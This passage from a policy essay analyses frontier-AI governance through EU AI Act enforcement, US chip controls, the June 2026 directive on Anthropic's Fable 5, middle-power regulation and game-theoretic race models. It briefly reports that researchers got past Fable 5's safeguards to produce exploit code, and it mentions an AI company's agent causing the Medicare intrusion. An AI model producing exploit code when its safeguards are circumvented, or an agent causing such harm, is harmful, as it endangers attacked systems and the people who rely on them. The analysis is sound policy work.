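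Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above the 10²⁵ threshold, have the heavier duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it from theft.

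A developer could try to avoid the EU's duties on model providers by keeping its model out of Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the European market, that company counts as the model's provider, so the duties fall on a company the Commission can find.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

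The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. If a fifth of that turnover came from Europe at a profit margin of 10 per cent, the developer would earn €1 billion a year there, less than one maximum fine. A developer that expected such fines regularly would do better to leave the European market. The value of that market to the developer, including profits it hopes to earn there later, therefore limits the Commission's leverage.

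The European Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model withdrawn yet. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the provider can then go to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's competition case over Google's shopping service took almost 14 years from the opening of the investigation to the final judgment. So far the Commission has mostly shaped developers' conduct through more cooperative means, such as guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. No one knows whether it would order a leading American model off the market.

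### Control of inputs: advanced chips

American export controls start from the opposite end. The EU puts conditions on what comes in, whereas the United States restricts what goes out.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026). The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American software or machinery. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to make an advanced chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The United States can enforce this requirement without sending anyone to Taiwan, because TSMC depends on American tools and customers and has a factory in Arizona.

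The bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to have a licence for a particular transaction from that moment on, with no public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the bureau has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In April 2025 it used one to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there. That summer the government agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

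If a government will lift a chip control in return for a share of the sales, the control does not look much like a safety rule. The controls influence who can train a large model, but they place no requirements on the developers who receive the chips, including on how carefully they train. Some treaty proposals would attach safety conditions to the supply. Smugglers also get chips past the controls, and a Chinese developer can avoid the controls by renting computers in a third country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such remote use under export law.

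### Control of access: the June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

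Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

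On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, including Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

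American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the hundred or so trusted US institutions, which included many Fortune 500 companies, according to a source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Everyone else still needed a licence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

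The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks described it as serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and reported that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, withholding Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence achieved little. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake and ran the comparison itself. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests.

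The order's legal basis is just as contested. The Commerce Department had never used its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies in this way, an export-control expert told Reuters, and nobody had applied export law to the use of an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. But a user who queries the model never receives the weights, and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers, a technique called distillation, so access gradually releases the technology. The essay argues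 that this reply is weak because the same rules do not treat the release of finished software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build cyberweapons, but this would more easily justify blocking those answers than barring all foreigners from using the model. He also reads the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that the House doubted whether existing law covered remote use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

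The legal doubts hardly mattered in practice. Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours. In the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' details. A host state may need to do little more than ask, since it has many other ways to put pressure on the company.

Foreign governments had much less influence. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House, and that the order cut off even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. The AI Act did not help, because it lets the Commission order a model withdrawn from the European market but does not let it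 require a company to supply one.

Christakis (2026), a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that Europeans should not read the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. The evidence supports him on intent, since the order treated all foreigners alike and also shut out Americans. European governments still learned that such an order can cut off their countries' access.

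### Do EU rules spread worldwide?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules come to govern business outside the EU. Companies may follow the EU's standard everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost more. Foreign governments may also copy EU rules. If both happened with frontier AI, the AI Act could provide many of the rules that an international body would otherwise make.

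The first route depends on whether a company can comply in Europe alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), reviews the dispute. Christoph (2026) argues that AI differs from data protection in this respect. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data to meet the EU's privacy law, so they had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. Iradukunda (2025) had already argued that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

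Each is right about different duties. A developer can send a confidential risk report to the Commission and to nobody else. But if it uses the same weights in Europe and Texas, it can't protect them from theft in only one of those markets. Safeguards fall between these two cases. Fable 5's filters are separate AI systems that check requests and answers, and a developer could in principle set them more loosely in some countries than in others.

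The June directive is a clearer example than European rules of a mandate that a company could not confine to its target. Lutnick aimed it at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. European rules depend mainly on where a company offers its product. Location is easier to check online than nationality, so a developer can more easily limit the effects of those rules to Europe.

A developer can also respond to EU rules by keeping its product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its licence denied European companies the right to use them. Apple held back a set of AI features there the same year, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and released the features the following spring. Neither case is clear evidence about the AI Act, because Meta's dispute was largely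 over data protection, but both show that a large company will forgo European customers for a time. The safety consequences are more serious than the loss of a product, because a model never offered in Europe can still help someone attack a European hospital, and the Commission loses most of its power over the developer.

Governments that regulate foreign companies can face trade pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. A government that uses access to its market to regulate American AI developers may therefore risk its own supply of chips. Trade pressure has had some success before, although not over AI. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

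The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, so the delay does not prove that American pressure worked. Still, governments considering copying the Act have seen the EU postpone a large part of it.

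### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues studied whether other governments are writing comparable law. They examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original laws, guidelines and strategies and recorded each relevant provision separately. They looked for duties to assess systemic risk, for model evaluation, for prohibitions and ways to detect breaches, and for serious incident reporting. Where a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding.

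Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of them had more than one provision in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where vague terms have no legal consequences. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

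The provisions mostly govern companies that use AI. Prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so the authorities must usually wait for someone to misuse it. Four-fifths of the public bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

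So far, this is fairly strong evidence against the second route of the Brussels effect. Governments have addressed the same subjects as the EU but have not adopted its central obligation. California, which is outside the sample and is home to most of the leading American developers, set its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its concepts of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" also have no direct counterpart in the AI Act.

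The percentages should be read with caution, because the study is a working paper and its team used AI models to help extract much of the material. The team chose jurisdictions partly for the languages its researchers could read, so the figure of sixteen out of twenty may not hold for other countries. The study lists France and Germany separately from the EU, although EU law binds both. Counting provisions gives a paragraph in a strategy the same weight as an enforceable article. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may have powers they do not publish. These limits have little effect on the finding that a duty on developers is missing, because that finding does not depend on how one counts.

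This may change, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers in the sample. The political scientist Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as the main sceptic, considers such efforts misdirected. He argues that states without a frontier developer can do little to constrain development and should concentrate on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that governments can close many of the gaps in their own law before any international agreement. Both could be right, since Kenya could create a legal duty but would still need some leverage over the developer to enforce it.

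### Which mismatches national law can reduce

National law helps most with the second form of mismatch, in which states make promises about decisions that firms take. The AI Act places duties directly on firms and lets the Commission punish violations. This approach works only in markets that developers cannot easily give up, so most smaller countries cannot use it.

National law has more difficulty addressing harm that comes from another state's territory. The Act measures systemic risk by its impact on the EU, so it protects someone in Peru only if the developer makes the same safer model available everywhere. American controls can keep a dangerous capability from foreign attackers, which may spare their victims in any country. But Lutnick's directive would not have stopped anything like the Medicare intrusion, in which an American company's own agent did the damage, because the directive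 restricted foreigners' use of a model and left the company's American staff free to run it.

Applying national law abroad mostly does not solve the problem that rules begin only at release. The EU's power over developers comes from its control of access to its market, and its exemption for research and testing leaves much of the work before release outside its rules. Chip controls apply before training starts, but they restrict foreign developers and set no standard of care. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which shows that the US government is prepared to restrict a developer's internal use of a model. The directive was meant to keep the model from foreigners, and the government has not yet restricted internal use to protect them.

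Control by the host state makes matters worse in one respect. Foreign users, hospitals and governments now know that they can lose access overnight to a model they depend on, without a hearing, and that Americans may get it back before them. The Commission's spokesperson concluded that Europe must strengthen its "technological sovereignty", and Australia hopes to attract developers for a similar reason. If such plans succeed, more governments will have real authority over a frontier developer, but each will also be reluctant to slow down its own national champion.

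## Why states may prefer racing to restraint

The United States and China have the legal power to slow their frontier developers down, and neither has used it much to protect people abroad. Sometimes a government fails to act because it misjudges the risk or listens too closely to the companies, but it may also have judged correctly that restraint would leave it worse off. States face an incentive gap because restraint would benefit the affected states as a group but not the state that exercises it.

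A state races when it pushes frontier AI ahead faster than its developers can make it safe, in order to overtake or keep up with a rival. Restraint means going slowly enough to take safety precautions.

### Five motives that look the same from outside

Free riding is the most familiar motive. One state's restraint lowers the risk for everyone, including a rival that carries on. The rival then faces the risk from one reckless programme rather than two, and it also gains the lead.

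A government that does not want to lead may still race because it fears coming second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Such fear can be mistaken. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, said in 1947 that had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2023). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear, so fear of Germany was not its only motive.

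Some governments want an advantage over their rivals as well as prosperity for themselves. A state that cares only about its own prosperity would accept a deal worth 5 to itself and 10 to its rival, but a state that cares mainly about its relative position might refuse.

An agreement that both sides would like to keep can still fail if each suspects the other will cheat. Governments also disagree about how large the risk is. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, speakers at the February 2025 summit told delegates from the opening address onwards that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction. A government that believes this has little reason to slow down, whatever its rivals do.

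All five motives lead to the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from outside why a given state is racing. But the motives call for different remedies. Inspections can reassure a state that distrusts its rival, but they don't help with a state that would race even if it knew the rival had stopped.

### A model with two states

Suppose two equally strong states each decide whether to race. The numbers in this model are invented. Each racing programme has a 5 per cent probability, p, of causing a disaster, in which each state loses D no matter who caused it. A state that races alone gains G from its lead, and the state it leaves behind loses S. If both race, neither gets ahead, but each faces the risk from two programmes. If both hold back, each gets 0.

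| Case | G, S, D | Expected loss per programme (pD) | Lone racer (G − pD) | State left behind (−S − pD) | Both race, each gets (−2pD) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10, 8, 100 | 5 | 5 | −13 | −10 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 6, 12, 180 | 9 | −3 | −21 | −18 | Do what the rival does |
| Restraint dominates | 10, 8, 300 | 15 | −5 | −23 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

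In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets −10 by racing too and −13 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get −10 each, although each would get 0 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, since either state would gain 5 by breaking its promise while the other kept to it.

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but may each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Here a state whose rival holds back would lose 3 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if the rival races, a state that holds back ends up 3 worse off than if it had raced too. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and states can move from racing to restraint if each is assured that the other will hold back. With these numbers, a state should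 hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the loss from being left behind were 15 rather than 12, it would need to be two-thirds sure.

In the last case, a disaster would be so damaging that a state does better to hold back even while its rival races. Racing would add a second source of disaster and spare the state a loss of only 8.

A state does better by racing than by holding back if G is greater than pD when its rival is restrained, or if S is greater than pD when its rival is racing. In a fourth possible case, pD is less than G but greater than S. With G = 10, S = 8 and D = 180, for instance, a lone racer gets 1, the state left behind gets −17, and each gets −18 if both race. Each state then wants to race only if the other does not, a situation game theorists call chicken, and the state that commits to racing first has the advantage.

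Disagreement about the risk can undo restraint even in the last row of the table. If one government puts p at 5 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, the second expects a loss of 6, which is less than either G or S, so it races. The first holds back and expects to lose 23. Proving its good faith would not help the first government, because the second doubts the danger and would race even against a rival it trusted.

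A wish for relative advantage has to be quite strong to have the same effect. Suppose each state counts half of its rival's competitive loss as its own gain, and half of its rival's gain as its own loss. G then rises to 14 and S to 13, both still below 15, so each state still holds back. If each counts its rival's gains and losses in full, G and S both become 18, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though each state would lose 300 in a disaster.

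*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a more extreme version of this motive. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a future one. Any state that slows down for safety therefore becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which leaves out the risk of disaster.

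The two-state model also makes simplifications. Adding the two risks together slightly overstates the danger if a disaster can happen only once, since two independent risks of 5 per cent combine to 9.75 per cent, not 10. The more important simplifications are that the states choose only once, are equally strong, and have no option between racing and restraint.

### The cost to everyone else

Two racing states also put other countries at risk. Suppose that ten states would each lose 100 in a disaster and only one of them can race. If racing gains that state 10 but adds a 5% chance of disaster, its expected loss from disaster is 5 and that of the other nine is 45 in total. The racing state has an expected net gain of 5, while the ten together have an expected net loss of 40, before counting what the others lose by falling behind.

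As with the American safeguard discussed earlier, the externality changes the outcome only in a middle range, here when the expected loss per state is between 1 and 10. The other nine states could in principle pay the racer to stop, and any sum between 5 and 45 would leave both sides better off, but each of the nine would prefer that the others pay.

Self-interest gives a host state more reason to prevent catastrophes than smaller harms, but competition with a rival weakens this incentive. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 300 for each state, and being left behind a loss of 20. A state facing a racing rival would then race, accepting an expected loss of 15 to avoid the loss of 20. Host states' self-interest is therefore a less reliable safeguard against catastrophe when two of them fear each other.

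### Why the formal models disagree

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

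The danger rises with enmity and falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the formulas give a 50 per cent risk of disaster when μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can raise the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if every team's capability is known to all. Teams that know they are closely matched have the strongest reason to skimp on safety, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams instead of two, the risk when nobody knows any team's capability rises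 from zero to 60 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept these payoffs but added luck. In their model, a state with a lead is more likely to win but can still lose, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much the lead helps. A lead of 0.1 gives about a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 per cent at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because neglecting safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

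Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, it is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind may stop cutting corners, while one that only suspects it is behind may gamble.

The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that there might have been no dangerous race if Moscow had credibly revealed how few missiles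 it had.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence tests it only weakly. The paper offers one case for each of four combinations of information and distance between the rivals, and missile counts measure how fast a state was building rather than how much safety it gave up. It is also hard to say where frontier AI falls on the decisiveness scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with fields where progress has become predictable, so showing two close rivals how close they are becomes more dangerous as governments grow more confident that extra chips and money will produce better models.

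In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to races in which the loser's tests are also dangerous. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to the other. This free riding makes the race riskier at every level of information. The extension may suit frontier AI better than the original model, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, before anyone had won the race.

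*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing makes development completely safe, while racing brings a 15 per cent risk of disaster if the racing state wins. If the states are equally capable, one that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time.

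When the states are bitter enemies and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a mutual pause is stable once a disaster would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Once it would be about 8.9 times as bad, each state does best to pause even if the other races. Between these thresholds, each state does best to match the other's choice, as in a stag hunt. If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to secure victory.

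When rivals are unequal, the leader can pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, subversion occurs when the harm from a disaster would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of the prize. A pause by the United States would therefore not necessarily lead China to pause. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier study of risky technology races, finds, however, that when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up.

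The 2013 and 2026 papers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster can be. Armstrong and colleagues assume that bitter enemies consider a rival's victory exactly as bad as a disaster, so a team has little to lose by taking risks. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be many times worse than defeat. The 2023 paper adds luck, which mainly changes whether openness helps.

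Roussel and colleagues also make a generous assumption about pausing. In their model, if both states pause, each still has an even chance of winning the race, with no risk. This resembles careful development more than a moratorium. If instead nobody built superintelligence or gained anything while both states paused, a state that broke the pause and raced alone would be sure to win. By the same arithmetic, the harm from a disaster would then have to be about 5.7 times the value of the prize, rather than 1.6 times, before racing alone stopped being worthwhile. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

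The paper cites a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public. It also predates the Paris summit, where governments showed less concern about losing control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They begin with a standard prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both show restraint, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 each, because racing brings several risks, including war and the misuse of an AI that works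 as intended. They also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance if rivals can steal the model or sabotage the data centre.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but in their revised table it never does worse than restraint. The two tie at 3 if the rival holds back, and racing wins by 1 to 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further argument that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If the lone racer's payoff fell slightly below 3, the game would become a stag hunt, which is close to how Katzke and Futerman (2024) see the race in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to bring war or loss of control, and that rational states therefore face a problem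 of trust.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled the race in two papers. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon model the returns that states earn during the race and states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate during the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

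The models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not what payoffs real governments see or whether ministers would calculate in this way. War games offer a little evidence. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies developing AI. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported in 2024 that races had been destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These are the facilitators' impressions of players who had nothing real at stake. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests how AI models act as decision-makers. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons; Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. These choices are evidence of the advice a minister might get from a chatbot, but weak evidence of what the minister would do.

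### What governments say they want

The United States has been the most explicit. The title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the words "Winning the Race", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the plan's claim that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. In the two-state model, such statements imply high values for both G and S. They don't show how bad the government thinks a disaster would be, and a government in a stag hunt might talk the same way if it expected its rival to race.

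China speaks more about cooperation. Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and much of China's AI policy aims to spread the technology through the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. Those who disagree can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That roadmap is company policy rather than state policy, although the Chinese state has shown that it can rein in Alibaba.

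China's proposals are hard to interpret because a state with much less computing power than its rival would benefit from sharing and restraint even if it planned to race later. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American policy may rest on the same kind of error as the missile race did, and could provoke the Chinese effort it is meant to beat.

The middle powers have asked for both growth and control. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the EU followed with a €200 billion fund. Organisations presenting on security threats had to do so in hotels around the city, RUSI reports. The twenty-two leaders' call for mandatory testing came nineteen months later. The signatories are not the same group as the governments that announced investments in Paris, so this is only weak evidence that governments changed their minds.

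Most middle powers resemble the nine bystanders in the ten-state example, exposed to a disaster and with no lead to gain. Anton Leicht, the sceptic about middle-power regulation, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that by default they would get all of AI's risks and few of its benefits. He advises them to build data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. His rough estimate is that a frontier model of their own would cost them $500 billion over four years, and he doubts that any government would pay its share. This bargain would give middle powers a stake in the benefits but could also weaken their interest in restraint, because a government that has approved a gigawatt data centre for a developer will be less keen to see that developer slow down.

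### Could any of them make an acceptable offer?

Two states may both stand to gain from an agreement that neither will propose. Leicht argues in his March 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to propose terms the others could accept. He thinks treaty advocates mistake the problem for one of coordination, which a sufficiently clever design could solve.

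By his account, the United States needs little from other countries on AI. It can regulate its own developers, it has no standard it wants others to adopt, and it prefers hard bargaining to diplomacy when foreign rules obstruct it. A Chinese proposal would fail without American support, because any middle power that followed it would risk losing access to American chips and models. Both great powers would also have to give outsiders some access to secret models and training methods to prove they were complying with an agreement. The middle powers lack the leverage and expertise to lead, and Washington and Beijing may see their proposals as an attempt to catch up.

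Leicht adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters, and that their views change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue and nearly failed when heads of government took an interest and reopened what their officials had settled. Agreement would be even harder to reach on a treaty if the talks began with deepfakes and ended with military power.

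Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are similarly pessimistic in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House. They infer that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry because it hosts so many of the largest companies. Hosting them does raise what the country gains from racing, but the inference goes too far because Americans would still suffer in a disaster. In the last row of the two-state table, that harm is enough to make restraint the better choice.

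Leicht's case is strongest on the United States, which needed no ally's help to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. It is weaker on China, since he writes that he is not a China expert and leaves the country's internal incentives aside. He explains why others might not follow a Chinese offer, but does not show that China has no reason to make one.

He also counts allies' participation in export controls among Washington's goals unrelated to AI. But the American effort to keep advanced chips from China depends on the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington does want something on AI from other governments, and it has chips and models to offer in return.

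*The IAEA Solution*, a formal study of technology races, describes a possible bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer to keep the pact even if no one enforces it. When the rewards of leading are high, however, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Leicht could reply that a government restricting China's access to chips is unlikely to share its discoveries with China.

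His own historical example gives some reason for hope. The great powers continued a naval arms race for years after the First World War, although the waste was obvious. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The cost of building frontier AI could one day have a similar effect, but companies and their investors pay most of it, so governments are under much less financial strain than Britain was.

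## Why firms gain little from complying

A frontier AI developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from its caution, including customers who leave for rivals, while most of the people it protects have no connection with the company. Companies and their investors pay for most of the race, which gives them a reason to want a slower one, and several company leaders have asked for that. But leaders can sincerely want rules and still spend too little on safety until somebody imposes them.

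### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has a new model ready. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer could spend another month testing the model and fixing what the tests reveal, at a cost of $100 million. During that month, some customers would switch to a rival, a few of them for good, and the developer would lose $800 million in profit as a result.

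The model could cause an accident that costs society $100 billion. The extra month would cut the chance of this from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The developer would bear $10 billion of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

| What the developer does ($ million) | Testing | Lost business | Its own expected accident loss | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
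| Releases at once, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Releases at once, certain to pay the maximum fine | 0 | 0 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Releases at once, loses the European market for a year | 0 | 0 | 300 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Waits alone | 100 | 800 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Waits because every rival must wait too | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

Waiting would cut the expected damage to society by $2 billion, but only $200 million of that saving would go to the developer. Waiting alone would cost the developer $900 million, so it releases the model at once.

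A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the ceiling for model providers under the EU's AI Act, comes to $600 million here, or about 11 days' revenue. A developer certain to pay it would still be $100 million better off breaking the rule than waiting alone. If the developer thought it had a 50 per cent chance of being fined, it would be $400 million better off. A certain fine would deter it only if waiting lost it less than $700 million in business, perhaps because its rivals were far behind.

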